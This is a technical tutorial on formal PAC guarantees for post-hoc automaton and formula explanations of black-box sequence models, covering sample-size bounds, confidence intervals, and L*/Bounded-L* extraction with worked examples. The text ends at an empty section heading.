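# Formal guarantees for post-hoc explanations of black-box sequence models

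## What does a formal guarantee for an explanation claim?

A sequence model is a machine-learning model that reads a finite sequence of symbols and returns a label, a number, or a probability for each symbol that might come next. One kind, the recurrent neural network, reads one symbol at a time and carries a vector of numbers, the state, from each step to the next. Another is the transformer, the architecture of today's large language models. Engineers use sequence models to sort system logs into normal and abnormal, pick out functional stretches of DNA, and classify or produce text. Training produces a large set of numerical weights, and inspecting them usually does not reveal why the model accepts one sequence and rejects another.

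One way to explain a model is to fit a simpler object, called a surrogate, to its behaviour. The surrogate may be a finite automaton, a logical formula or a decision tree. A person can read it or use a program to prove properties of it. Fitting one may require only black-box access, meaning the ability to submit inputs and read outputs without seeing weights, internal states or training data. The surrogate might differ from the model, but random testing can bound how often it does. A formal guarantee for an explanation is such a bound together with a confidence level.

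### Words, languages and automata

The vocabulary comes from formal language theory. An alphabet Σ is a finite set of symbols, a word is a finite sequence of them, and Σ* is the set of all words, including the empty one. The symbols need not be letters. *Property Checking with Interpretable Error Characterization for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Mayr, Yovine and Visca, 2021) studies a network that models an online shop. Each symbol is a customer's action, such as opening a session or buying the contents of the cart, and a word is a series of these actions.

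A yes/no model M accepts some words and rejects the rest. Its language is the set of words that it accepts:

$$L(M) = \{\, w \in \Sigma^* : M(w) = 1 \,\}$$

A "language" in this sense is a set of sequences, usually infinite, and has nothing to do with meaning. Explaining a yes/no model as a whole means describing this set in a finite, readable form.

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) is the classic form. It consists of a finite set of states, one of which is the start state, a rule that gives exactly one next state for every state and symbol, and a subset of states that count as accepting. To classify a word, one begins at the start state, follows one transition per symbol, and looks at where one ends up. Here is a DFA with two states over the alphabet {a, b, c}:

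| State | on a | on b | on c | if the word ends here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q0 (start) | q1 | q0 | q0 | reject |
| q1 | q1 | q1 | q1 | accept |

On the word cba, the automaton stays in q0 for c and b, then moves to q1 on a, so it accepts the word. On cbb it never leaves q0, so it rejects the word. The language of this DFA is the set of words that contain at least one a. In *A Formal Language Approach to Explaining RNNs*, Ghosh and Neider (2020) trained a recurrent network on this language. Over 250 repetitions, an existing extraction method returned DFAs that averaged two states and fully agreed with the network on a separate set of test words.

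Few networks have a DFA that matches them exactly. A DFA's only memory is its current state, so no DFA can check that parentheses balance at every nesting depth, and a recurrent network can have a language that no DFA recognizes. This is why researchers are interested in surrogates that are approximately right.

### After training, and for how many inputs?

A post-hoc explanation is produced for a model that has already been trained. The alternative is a model designed to be readable, such as a short decision tree that makes the predictions itself and so needs no surrogate.

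Post-hoc explanations differ in how many inputs they cover. A global surrogate, such as the two-state DFA for the network above, describes the network's answer on every word. An explanation for a region covers only the words the user selects. Ghosh and Neider let the user select them with a formula of linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation for properties of sequences. When they selected the words that contain a b, their program returned a formula meaning "contains an a and contains a b". An explanation of a single prediction covers one word. For cba, it might be that the network's answer depends on the final a.

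Researchers disagree about which of these is worth having. Da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, argue that explanations of individual predictions do little to characterise a model as a whole, and that one should extract a surrogate for the whole language and reason about that. Ghosh and Neider object that global surrogates can have hundreds of states, which makes them opaque too. Both complaints seem fair. The definitions below cover the global case. To apply them to a region, one compares the surrogate with the model's answers inside that region and counts every word outside it as rejected.

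### The guarantee in symbols and in words

Two kinds of query matter when fitting a surrogate. A membership query submits one chosen word and reads the model's answer. An equivalence query asks whether a proposed surrogate matches the model on every word and, if it doesn't, returns a counterexample, a word on which the two differ. A black-box model answers membership queries directly, but equivalence queries are harder to answer because there are infinitely many words to compare. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) consider the problem probably intractable even with access to the network's internal states.

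The tester therefore approximates by fixing a probability distribution D over words (the test distribution), drawing words from it at random, and comparing the surrogate's answer with the black box's on each. If the answers differ on a word, that word is certainly a counterexample. If they agree on every word drawn, the tester certifies the surrogate, though this certificate can be mistaken.

Write S for the surrogate. Its disagreement error is the probability that a word drawn from D gets different answers from S and M:

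$$\mathrm{err}_D(S, M) = \Pr_{w \sim D}\,[\, S(w) \neq M(w) \,]$$

The guarantee has the name "probably approximately correct", or PAC. It takes an error tolerance ε and a failure probability δ, both between 0 and 1, and requires that

$$\Pr\,[\, \text{the procedure certifies an } S \text{ with } \mathrm{err}_D(S, M) > \varepsilon \,] \le \delta$$

In words: with confidence at least 1 − δ, the procedure does not certify a surrogate that disagrees with the model on more than a fraction ε of the inputs drawn from D. "Approximately" refers to ε and "probably" to δ. The two probabilities concern different things. The one inside the disagreement error is about a fresh word, drawn after all the testing is over. The outer one is about the luck of the test draw, because an unlucky set of tests can miss a disagreement that is in fact common. (How many tests keep that risk below δ is a matter of arithmetic,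 and the number does not depend on the size of the model.)

The definition tolerates rare disagreements. Suppose the network trained on "contains an a" also wrongly accepts the word made of ten b's, but makes no other mistakes. Let D pick a length from 1 to 10 with equal chances, and then each symbol with equal chances. The probability of drawing that word is 1/10 × (1/3)^10, or about 1.7 in a million. The two-state DFA disagrees with the network on that word but still satisfies any ε that experimenters are likely to choose. Ghosh and Neider set ε to 0.05, which allows 50,000 disagreements per million words, while Mayr and colleagues went down to 0.00005, which allows 50. Readers therefore learn very little from the label "PAC" without the numbers.

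The parameter δ bounds the probability that the procedure issues a false certificate, not the probability that a certificate is false once issued. Suppose an auditor runs the procedure with δ = 0.05 on a thousand models, and the procedure can propose no adequate surrogate for any of them. The auditor should expect up to fifty certificates, all of them false.

A complete statement of the guarantee specifies the model, the surrogate, the test distribution, ε, and δ. Changing any of these makes a new claim that needs new tests. The old certificate no longer applies if a developer retrains the model, or prunes two states from a certified automaton to make it easier to read. The test distribution is the easiest part to leave vague in a report, and choosing it takes the most judgement.

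### Where the definition comes from

The idea goes back to the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, whose *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984) sought a precise account of how a machine could acquire a concept without being programmed with it. His learner has two sources of information. A routine called EXAMPLES returns random positive instances of the concept from an arbitrary probability distribution. A routine called ORACLE answers membership queries, which ask whether the concept applies to a case the learner has constructed. Valiant calls a class of concepts learnable if some algorithm, for every such distribution and in a feasible number of steps, has probability at least 1 − 1/h of finding a program that never wrongly answers yes and misses at most 1/h of the positive instances, weighted by frequency. The parameter h limits both the error and the failure probability, so both are at most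 5 percent when h = 20. Valiant remarked that two separate parameters would be more precise. Later work uses two, and usually counts both false positives and false negatives as errors.

Mayr and Yovine (2018), in *Regular Inference on Artificial Neural Networks*, applied this to explanation with an algorithm that builds a DFA approximately correct with respect to a neural network. The network serves as the oracle, a role for which Valiant had suggested a human expert or a database of past observations. Valiant's learner may assume that the concept belongs to the class from which it draws its answer, but this assumption may not hold for a trained network. The search may therefore never reach a DFA that passes the tests, in which case there is no certificate at the requested ε and δ.

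### Agreement, correctness and mechanism

When a report says "this automaton explains the network, with 95 percent confidence", the PAC guarantee covers only agreement (the automaton gives the same answers as the network). A reader might instead take the statement as a claim about correctness (the network gives the right answers about the world, or follows the rule that its developers intended) or mechanism (the automaton shows how the network arrives at its answers).

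A surrogate that agrees with a network is often also correct about the language the network was trained on. Weiss and colleagues trained 54 networks on random languages that small DFAs can describe, and in 36 cases their extraction recovered exactly the training language. But they also trained a network to recognise simple email addresses. It reached 100 percent accuracy on 40,000 training words and 2,000 test words, yet they found that it accepted 25.net, which is not an email address. A surrogate that agrees with this network must also accept 25.net, so an automaton that captured the correct rule for addresses would be a worse explanation of the network.

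Ghosh and Neider report a similar case. They trained a network on the rule "every a is followed at once by b", and it scored 100 percent on its test set, but the formula their program extracted differed from the rule. The network had not fully learned the rule, since it accepts a word found during testing that begins abcabac and breaks the rule at its third a. The differing formula alone would not have shown this, because a surrogate with ε = 0.05 can deviate from the model. Membership queries can thus expose a failure of correctness if someone has the intended rule to compare against. The PAC bound itself does not refer to that rule.

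The disagreement error cannot show that a network works internally like a DFA, because it depends on the model only through its language, L(M). Two networks with the same language, one recurrent and one a transformer, have the same disagreement error with respect to every surrogate, however they work internally. Inferring a mechanism is more tempting because a DFA moves between states, and it is easy to assume that the network does too. Ghosh and Neider state explicitly that they explain input-output behaviour, not internal workings.

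There is some evidence that agreement with a network's answers cannot identify its mechanism, even when the network is fixed. Weiss and colleagues took nine networks trained on ten-state languages and extracted automata of ten or eleven states from eight of them. They then tried, on the same networks, an older method that divides the space of internal states into boxes and makes each box a state of the automaton. It did not finish in 1,000 seconds, and its partial automata often had more than 60,000 states. On the words these automata covered, they frequently agreed with the network more than 99 percent of the time. Automata with ten states or more than 60,000 can match the network's answers, so a match is not evidence that the network itself has ten states.

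### How this differs from a fidelity score

Most work on surrogates reports fidelity, the share of a test set on which the surrogate and the model agree. Weiss and colleagues, for example, compared the automata from those nine networks with the networks on 1,000 random words at each of several lengths. Average agreement was at least 99.8 percent at every length, including 1,000.

These are good scores, and such a score can support a guarantee if the test meets certain conditions. If a tester fixes the surrogate first, then draws 1,000 words independently from a named distribution and finds no disagreement, the tester can conclude with 95 percent confidence that the surrogate's error on that distribution is at most about 0.3 percent. Reported scores often fail to meet one of these conditions. The test words may be an assembled mixture of accepted and rejected cases that does not match any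 population of inputs of interest. Or the experimenter may have revised the surrogate after seeing the test words, so that part of the agreement comes from fitting the surrogate to those words.

The methods also differ in when the search stops. Weiss and colleagues' method stops when the proposed automaton matches a simplified picture of the network's internal states. They note that this does not establish equivalence with the network, and they leave a guarantee to future work. In one of their runs, the method stopped at a two-state automaton that fit the network poorly. A PAC procedure stops only when the surrogate passes the random test, so a surrogate that often disagrees with the model on inputs drawn from D has at most a δ chance of being accepted.

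### What a developer or an auditor gains

Mayr and colleagues have in mind uses where a wrong answer can have serious consequences, such as intrusion detection, driving and the analysis of medical records. One of their networks classified logs from a distributed file system as normal or abnormal. It never classified an abnormal log as normal on its test data, but their procedure found that it could, which gives a developer a reason to retrain it before release.

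Black-box tests suit an outside auditor, who often has no access to the model's weights and would have trouble interpreting them anyway. A second auditor can also check the resulting claim by drawing fresh words from the same distribution D and counting disagreements.

The larger gain comes from analysing the surrogate afterwards. *Extracting Robust Register Automata from Neural Networks over Data Sequences* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes automata extraction as a way to obtain surrogates that one can analyse symbolically. For a DFA, a program can settle questions about all words at once. Suppose it proves that the surrogate accepts no word in which a customer pays for an empty cart. The model and the surrogate then disagree on any such word that the model accepts, so these words have a total probability of at most ε under D, with the same confidence as before. Without a bound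 on the disagreement error, the proof would apply only to the automaton.

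## How many tests does a guarantee need?

Suppose a surrogate's disagreement error is above ε. A word drawn from the test distribution D then reveals a disagreement with probability greater than ε, and fails to reveal one with probability less than 1 − ε. If the tester draws m words independently, the chance that none of them reveals a disagreement is less than

$$(1-\varepsilon)^m \le e^{-\varepsilon m}$$

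where the inequality holds because 1 − x is never larger than e^(−x). The tester wants this chance to be at most δ. Setting e^(−εm) ≤ δ and taking natural logarithms gives

$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$$

For ε = δ = 0.05 this comes to 60 words. Solving 0.95^m ≤ 0.05 directly gives 59, so the approximation adds only one word. The argument depends only on how often the model and the surrogate disagree, so 60 words suffice for a network of any size.

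The number of test words grows much faster as the tolerance ε shrinks than as the failure probability does. A disagreement that turns up once in 1/ε words takes on the order of 1/ε draws to find, so a tolerance ten times smaller needs ten times as many words. Dividing the failure probability by ten takes only about 2.3/ε more words, because each further batch of the same size divides the chance of missing every disagreement by the same factor.

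Both effects appear in the runs where Mayr and colleagues extracted automata from a network trained on balanced parentheses. At ε = δ = 0.005, the last test of each run averaged 1,899 words. The average rose to 203,007 when ε was a hundred times smaller, and only to 295,111 when δ was also a hundred times smaller. Mean running time rose from about 3 seconds to 10 and then 12, so even strict settings are practical for a small network.

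The derivation assumes that the draws are independent. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, calls this the only unverifiable assumption in such bounds. A tester can satisfy it by generating words with a random number generator. It is harder to satisfy with 60 consecutive entries from a system log, because neighbouring entries tend to resemble each other and may amount to far fewer than 60 independent tests.

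### Repeated attempts

The calculation so far covers one surrogate and one test. An extraction procedure usually needs several attempts. When a test produces a counterexample, the procedure revises the surrogate and tests again. Each new test gives a bad surrogate another chance to pass by chance. If a procedure tested twenty surrogates in a row with 60 words each, and each had an error just above 5 percent, the probability that at least one passed would be about 61 percent.

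Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, solved this by making each test longer than the last. The i-th surrogate has to agree with the model on

$$q_i = \left\lceil \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + i\ln 2\right)\right\rceil$$

fresh words. Substituting q_i for m in the first bound shows that a surrogate with error above ε passes the i-th test with probability at most δ/2^i. The chance that a bad surrogate passes at any attempt is at most the sum of these:

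$$\frac{\delta}{2} + \frac{\delta}{4} + \frac{\delta}{8} + \dots = \delta$$

Adding up the chances in this way (a union bound) is valid even though the attempts depend on one another, as they do when each surrogate is a repaired version of the previous one. But the tester has to draw the words for each test after that test's surrogate has been chosen.

| Attempt | Words at ε = δ = 0.05 | Words at ε = δ = 0.005 |
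|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74 | 1,199 |
| 2 | 88 | 1,337 |
| 3 | 102 | 1,476 |
| 5 | 130 | 1,753 |
| 10 | 199 | 2,446 |

The first attempt tests 74 words instead of 60 because it may use only half of δ, with the rest reserved for later attempts. Ghosh and Neider use the same schedule for logical formulas, and da Silva and Yovine still use it in 2026 for automata that read trees.

The total number of words tested grows with the square of the number of attempts, because each attempt adds a test and each test uses more words than the last. Ten attempts at ε = δ = 0.05 take up to 1,366 words, close to the roughly 1,400 that Ghosh and Neider report for the formula "contains an a and contains a b".

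This is also why the total depends on the complexity of the target, even though no single test does. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (2023) calculates this total for Moore machines, which are automata that attach an output to each state. For a target with n states and c possible outputs, its learner needs at most n + c − 1 equivalence queries, so the total number of test words grows roughly as (n + c)²/ε when δ is fixed.

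Halving the allowance each time is only a convention, and any shares of δ that add up to at most δ would work. If attempt i received δ/(i(i + 1)), the first test would still take 74 words, but the twentieth would take 181 instead of 338. The difference hardly matters when queries are nearly free, but it might matter to an auditor who pays for each one.

### When the surrogate's complexity matters

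The formula for q_i does not include the number of states. A surrogate with a thousand states needs no more test words than one with two, because the tester fixes the surrogate before drawing the words, so only one candidate could pass by luck. Langford describes this as a game in which a learner must commit to a classifier without knowing the test examples, and a verifier then draws them.

A surrogate's agreement with the model on the words it was fitted to does not guarantee agreement on other words. An automaton can memorise the sample by accepting exactly the sampled words that the model accepted and rejecting all others. It would score perfectly on the sample but might be wrong almost everywhere else. Logical formulas can do this too. Ghosh and Neider point out that LTL can describe any finite set of words exactly.

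A bound for this case has to cover every surrogate that the fitting could have returned. Call this set H and suppose that it is finite. Any one member with error above ε agrees with the model on all m words with probability at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such members, so the chance that any of them does so is at most |H|e^(−εm). Requiring this to be at most δ gives the finite-class bound:

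$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln|H| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

With this many words, and with confidence 1 − δ, every surrogate in H that agrees with the model on all of them has error at most ε. This holds however the fitting procedure chose among these surrogates.

To use the bound for automata one has to count them. Domaratzki, Kisman and Shallit, in *On the Number of Distinct Languages Accepted by Finite Automata*, give a short argument for DFAs with n states and k symbols. There are 2^n ways to choose the accepting states and n^(kn) ways to fill in the transitions. The names of the states other than the start state don't matter, which allows division by (n − 1)!. Therefore

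$$|H| \le \frac{2^n\, n^{kn}}{(n-1)!}$$

For an alphabet of three symbols and ε = δ = 0.05, the numbers are:

| States | ln of the bound on \|H\| | Words if judged on the fitting data | Words in one fresh test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.5 | 171 | 60 |
| 10 | 63.2 | 1,325 | 60 |
| 100 | 1,091.7 | 21,895 | 60 |

A more exact count of the languages would not reduce the number of test words much. Domaratzki and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of languages, and putting that bound into the formula still gives 1,152 words for ten states.

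The person fitting the automaton must also choose the maximum number of states before seeing the data, or divide δ among the possible sizes. This is awkward for a network that no automaton matches exactly, because a smaller ε may require a larger automaton, which also increases ln|H|. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) studies a learner that receives only random examples, so it needs an assumption about how fast the required automaton grows as ε shrinks.

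The logarithm can still make a huge class manageable. Suppose a model accepts exactly one string of 30 bits. There are more than a billion candidates, but ln|H| is only about 21, and 476 random strings are enough at ε = δ = 0.05. Angluin uses this family of sets to show that exact identification is much harder: a learner with only equivalence queries may need 2^30 − 1 of them. The price of the saving is that the learner might never find the accepted string. If D is uniform, a surrogate that accepts some other string disagrees with the model on just two strings in a billion, so it easily meets the tolerance. (Whether an auditor can live with that is a question about rare behaviour, which comes later.)

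Sequences that the learner chose cannot replace random ones either. Da Silva and Yovine's program records how often a model accepts sequences with mismatched brackets among the learner's queries. They warn that this rate gives no PAC bound on how often the model accepts such sequences in general, because the learner's search determined which ones it tried. A single accepted sequence with mismatched brackets still proves that the model accepts some of them.

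### What if some tests fail?

The tests above are pass or fail, and one disagreement is enough to fail. Sometimes a tester wants to keep the surrogate and report how often it is wrong. Suppose the tester fixes the surrogate, draws m fresh words and finds k disagreements. Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, gives with confidence 1 − δ

$$\mathrm{err}_D(S,M) \le \frac{k}{m} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

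To bring the margin (the square-root term) down to ε, the tester needs m = ln(1/δ)/(2ε²) words. At ε = δ = 0.05 this is 600 words, ten times the 60 needed for a clean pass. At ε = δ = 0.005 it is 105,967, a hundred times the 1,060 for a clean pass.

The square comes from how averages fluctuate. If the true error is p, the observed share of disagreements among m words has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/m), so halving the uncertainty takes four times as many words. The share fluctuates much less when p is close to zero, but Hoeffding's inequality gives the same bound for every p.

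The Clopper–Pearson bound takes it into account by using the exact binomial distribution, which describes the number of heads in m tosses of a biased coin. Its upper limit is the largest error rate that would still produce k or fewer disagreements with probability at least δ:

$$\bar{p} = \max\left\{p : \sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{m}{j}p^j(1-p)^{m-j} \ge \delta\right\}$$

For k = 0, the sum reduces to (1 − p)^m, which is the bound for a clean pass. Langford compares the two methods on a classifier with 38 errors in 100 tests. With δ = 0.1, the Hoeffding interval runs from 0.26 to 0.50 and the exact Clopper–Pearson interval from 0.30 to 0.47. The gap widens when errors are rare, as they should be for a good surrogate. With 2 disagreements in 1,000 words, the upper limit at 95 percent confidence is about 4.1 percent by Hoeffding and 0.63 percent by Clopper–Pearson. A computer can calculate the exact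 limit instantly, so there is little reason to report the looser Hoeffding limit.

Langford also warns against the common habit of reporting the average plus or minus two standard deviations. When a test finds no errors, the estimated standard deviation is zero, so the interval has zero width, even if the test had only five words. In his experiments with decision trees, some of these intervals also extended below 0 or above 1.

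If an extraction stops before any surrogate passes its test, it can still report a Clopper–Pearson bound on the last surrogate's error rate. The simplest valid way to get this bound is to test that surrogate on a new batch of words drawn after the search ends.

### What δ does not mean

δ limits how often the procedure issues a false certificate, not the chance that a given certificate is false. The probability that δ limits is over the sampled words and the algorithm's random choices, as *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) states.

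The probability that a particular certified surrogate is bad also depends on how many bad ones were tested. Suppose we test 1,000 surrogates once each, using 60 words at ε = 0.05. If 100 of them match their models perfectly and the other 900 have error rates just above 5 percent, all 100 good ones pass, along with about 41 of the bad ones, so about 29 percent of the certificates are false. If a tester instead starts by treating every error rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then after a clean pass on 60 words the chance of an error rate above 5 percent is about 4.4 percent. This is close to δ only because of the starting assumption, which does not come from the test.

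Notation can also cause mistakes. *PAC Learning-Based Verification and Model Synthesis* (2015) uses δ for the confidence rather than the failure probability, so its version of Angluin's formula contains ln(1/(1 − δ)). Someone who enters 0.05, meaning a 5 percent failure probability, gets 15 words for the first test instead of 74. A surrogate that is wrong on 5 percent of words would pass a 15-word test 46 percent of the time.

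Finally, δ does not limit how often the procedure rejects a surrogate that is good enough. With ε = 0.05, a surrogate with an error of 1 percent is well within the tolerance, but it passes the 74-word test only 48 percent of the time. By the tenth attempt, when the test has 199 words, it passes only 14 percent of the time. The search therefore tends to continue until it finds a surrogate with an error far below ε, which may partly explain why certified automata often agree with their networks much more closely than the certificate requires.

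## How is an automaton extracted with a guarantee?

Random tests can certify a surrogate, but an algorithm has to propose it first. For DFAs this is usually L*, which Angluin (1987) published in *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples*. She proved that membership and equivalence queries together are enough to exactly learn any regular language, that is, any language that some DFA recognizes. When L* is applied to a neural network, the network answers the membership queries, and random tests replace the equivalence queries. This works well as long as a reasonably small DFA comes close to the network's behaviour.

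### The observation table

L* stores the answers to its membership queries in an observation table. Each row is labeled by a prefix (the beginning of a word) and each column by an ending. The cell in row u and column v contains 1 if the model accepts the word uv and 0 if it rejects it. The prefixes in the upper rows represent states. The lower rows extend these prefixes by one symbol and determine the transitions.

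If two prefixes have different rows, some ending turns one into an accepted word and the other into a rejected word. A correct DFA must reach different states after these prefixes, because from the same state that ending would give the same result for both. Two prefixes with equal rows might still need different states, but L* treats them as one state until a query separates them.

The table has to meet two conditions before L* builds a DFA from it:

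- It must be closed, which means that every lower row equals some upper row. Otherwise some transition leads to a state that the table doesn't have yet. L* then moves the offending row to the upper part and adds its one-symbol extensions below.
- It must be consistent, which means that two upper prefixes with equal rows still have equal rows after the same symbol is attached to both. Otherwise L* adds a column that tells the two prefixes apart.

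Each distinct upper row then becomes a state of the DFA. The row of the empty word is the start state, and a state accepts if its row has a 1 in the column for the empty ending. From the state of u, the symbol a leads to the state whose row equals the row of ua.

### A complete run

Mayr (2019), in *Regular Inference over Recurrent Neural Networks*, works through the language (ab)*, which consists of the empty word λ, ab, abab and so on. L* begins with λ as its only upper prefix and its only ending, and queries λ, a and b:

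| Prefix | Part | λ |
|---|---|---|
| λ | upper | 1 |
| a | lower | 0 |
| b | lower | 0 |

The table is not closed, because no upper row contains 0. L* moves a to the upper part and queries aa and ab:

| Prefix | Part | λ |
|---|---|---|
| λ | upper | 1 |
| a | upper | 0 |
| b | lower | 0 |
| aa | lower | 0 |
| ab | lower | 1 |

This table is closed and consistent, so it gives a two-state DFA. The start state is accepting, and both symbols lead from it to the other state. From that state, *a* loops back to the same state and *b* returns to the start. This DFA accepts every word in (*ab*)*, but it also accepts *bb*. Suppose the equivalence query returns *bb* as the counterexample.

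L* adds bb and its prefix b to the upper part, and their extensions to the lower part. With only the λ column, the rows of a and b are equal, but attaching b to both gives ab, which is in the language, and bb, which is not. The table is therefore inconsistent, and L* adds a column for the ending b:

| Prefix | Part | λ | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ | upper | 1 | 0 |
| a | upper | 0 | 1 |
| b | upper | 0 | 0 |
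| bb | upper | 0 | 0 |
| aa | lower | 0 | 0 |
| ab | lower | 1 | 0 |
| ba | lower | 0 | 0 |
| bba | lower | 0 | 0 |
| bbb | lower | 0 | 0 |

The upper part now has three distinct rows, so the new DFA has three states:

| State | on a | on b | if the word ends here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 0 (start) | 0 1 | 0 0 | accept |
| 0 1 | 0 0 | 1 0 | reject |
| 0 0 | 0 0 | 0 0 | reject |

This is the correct automaton, and the second equivalence query confirms it. The whole run used 14 different words as membership queries.

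L* always proposes the smallest DFA that fits all the answers so far, so every counterexample forces at least one new state. The number of distinct upper rows can't exceed n, the number of states in the smallest correct DFA. If the language is regular, L* therefore makes at most n proposals. Weiss and colleagues note that its running time is polynomial in n, the size of the alphabet and the length of the longest counterexample.

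### Random tests in place of the equivalence query

When the model is a neural network, random tests on Angluin's schedule replace the equivalence query. The first string on which the network and the proposed DFA disagree goes to L* as the counterexample. If the tests find no disagreement, the search stops and the tester certifies the DFA.

Suppose that, in the run above, D picks a length from 1 to 10 and then each symbol uniformly at random. The two-state DFA is wrong on about 28 percent of words drawn from D. The first test at ε = δ = 0.05 uses 74 words, and the chance that the DFA is right on all of them is less than one in ten billion. The counterexample may be a word other than bb, such as bab, which would add different rows to the table but lead to the same three-state DFA.

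### Why the search may not stop

The bound of n proposals does not hold if no DFA recognizes the network's language. For example, if a network recognizes balanced brackets at every depth, every DFA fails at some depth, and L* with exact equivalence queries would propose larger and larger DFAs forever.

Mayr cites a proof that recurrent networks can simulate any computer program, but the proof assumes numbers of unlimited precision. On a real computer, a recurrent network whose state consists of 50 32-bit numbers has at most 2^1600 states, so its language is regular. This doesn't help in practice, because L* would take too long to find that many states.

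Random tests make it easier to stop the search, because the DFA only has to be right on most words drawn from D. Some DFA within the tolerance seems always to exist, although Mayr argues that there may be none. For any D, one can choose a maximum length such that longer words have a total probability of at most ε. A DFA that agrees with the network on all words up to this length and rejects all longer words then has an error of at most ε. However, this DFA may be enormous, and L* may not find one as accurate in a reasonable time. If D draws only words of up to 20 symbols from an alphabet of three, the search must end eventually because no word can be a counterexample twice, but there are more than five billion such words.

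### Capping the number of states

Mayr and Yovine's solution in *Regular Inference on Artificial Neural Networks* is Bounded-L*, a version of L* with a limit on the size of the search. The original version caps both the number of states and the length of the membership queries. The version that Mayr and colleagues analyse in 2021 keeps only the cap on states:

1. Fill the table until it is closed and consistent, and build a DFA.
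2. Test the DFA on a fresh random sample.
3. If it passes, return it as certified.
4. If it fails and has fewer states than the cap, add the counterexample to the table and go back to step 1.
5. If it fails and has reached the cap, return it along with the counterexample, marked as not equivalent.

A DFA that passes has the full guarantee at the requested ε and δ despite the cap. A DFA that fails can also exceed the cap slightly, because the algorithm checks the size only after building the DFA. In one of Mayr's experiments, a cap of 10 states led to DFAs with 11 to 13 states.

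A failed test still tells us something about the DFA. If it disagrees with the network on 5 words out of 199, its error is probably not 40 percent. Theorem 1 of Mayr and colleagues turns the number of disagreements k into a weaker tolerance, ε̃(k), which holds at the original confidence 1 − δ. Let q_i be the number of words in the i-th test, and let n now be the cap on states. Then

$$\tilde\varepsilon(k) = \max_{1\le i\le n}\; \frac{1}{q_i-k}\left(q_i\,\varepsilon + \ln\binom{q_i}{k}\right)$$

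For k = 0 this is simply ε.

### Does the proof hold?

The proof considers a DFA whose error p is larger than ε̃(k). The probability that such a DFA has exactly k disagreements in the i-th test is

$$\binom{q_i}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{q_i-k}$$

Mayr and colleagues drop the factor p^k, which is at most 1, and replace 1 − p with the larger e^(−p). They choose ε̃(k) so that the result is at most δ/2^i, and these bounds add up to less than δ over all attempts.

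The tester reads k off the sample instead of choosing it in advance, so the theorem needs a bound on the probability of k *or fewer* disagreements. Fewer disagreements would lead to an even more favourable claim about the same DFA. A bound on the probability of exactly k disagreements is not enough. In 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, even the most likely count, 500 heads, has a probability of only 2.5 percent. If we rejected the fair coin whenever the observed count had a probability below 5 percent, we would reject it after every possible outcome.

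Fortunately, the expression in the proof also bounds this larger probability. If there are at most k disagreements among q_i words, then some set of q_i − k words contains none. For any particular set of that size, the probability of this is (1 − p)^(q_i − k). The number of such sets is the binomial coefficient in the formula, so by the union bound

$$\Pr[\,k \text{ or fewer disagreements}\,] \le \binom{q_i}{k}(1-p)^{q_i-k}$$

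This is exactly what remained after Mayr and colleagues dropped p^k. The theorem is therefore correct with ε̃(k) unchanged, and the written proof needs only this extra step.

The result is quite loose, though. One reason is the maximum over all attempts, which comes from the first and shortest test even if the search ended much later. It is unnecessary, because the allowances still add up to less than δ when each attempt uses its own value. The union bound also wastes a lot, and the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) limit avoids this. Here is what the alternatives give for a search at ε = δ = 0.05 that ends at the tenth attempt with 5 disagreements in 199 words:

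| Method | Upper limit on the error |
|---|---|
| Theorem 1 as stated | 29.4% |
| Same formula, tenth attempt only | 16.3% |
| Exact binomial limit with the tenth attempt's share of δ | 9.9% |
| Exact binomial limit if a fresh batch of 199 words also has 5 disagreements | 5.2% |

The last limit is lower because the fresh batch can use all of δ, and it costs only 199 more queries.

In his earlier analysis, Mayr also considered keeping ε fixed and calculating a new failure probability instead, but he points out that the result can be greater than 1. In this example it would be about 150,000, which gives no guarantee about the DFA.

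### One bracket type and two

Mayr and colleagues tested extraction on two networks trained on balanced brackets. For the first, they generated 550,000 random sequences of up to 20 symbols, using one type of bracket and a neutral symbol c. They trained the network on 500,000 of these, and it reached 100 percent accuracy on the rest. The second network, trained on the same amount of data with two types of bracket, reached 99.646 percent, or about 177 errors in 50,000 sequences. They ran the extraction five times at each setting, with a limit of 300 seconds per run for the second network.

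| Requested ε (δ = 0.005) | One bracket type | Two types: mean ε̃ | Two types: mean words in last test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | all runs passed | 0.0056 | 1,795 |
| 0.0005 | all runs passed | 0.044 | 18,222 |
| 0.00005 | all runs passed | 0.162 | 186,372 |

With one bracket type, the runs at the strictest ε ended after about seven proposals, judging by the size of their last tests. A DFA only has to count the open brackets in this case. With two types, it also has to track the type of each one, so ten open brackets can occur in 1,024 combinations instead of one. The second network's errors make extraction harder still, because L* does not allow for noise and may need extra states to reproduce each mistake.

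The two-type results look paradoxical because asking for a smaller error led to a larger one. This is partly because ε̃ is loose. In a run with ε̃ = 0.162 and a last test of 186,372 words, the observed share of disagreements and the exact limit on the error are both below 4 percent. For ε̃ = 0.044 and 18,222 words, the observed share is about 0.7 percent. But these shares are still far above the requested tolerances and worse than the results at ε = 0.005, where the low mean implies that most runs passed.

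A likely explanation is that a strict test rejects DFAs that a looser one would have accepted, and the search then continues until it hits a limit. Bounded-L* returns the last DFA it built, which may have a larger error than an earlier one because fixing one counterexample can change the DFA's answers on many other words. One could keep every proposed DFA, pick the one with the lowest observed disagreement rate, and measure its error on a fresh batch.

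The pattern also appeared with a network that models a car's cruise control. Requested values of 0.01 and 0.001 gave mean values of 0.073 and 0.227, and at 0.0001 every run reached the 200-second limit.

### The same network, different automata

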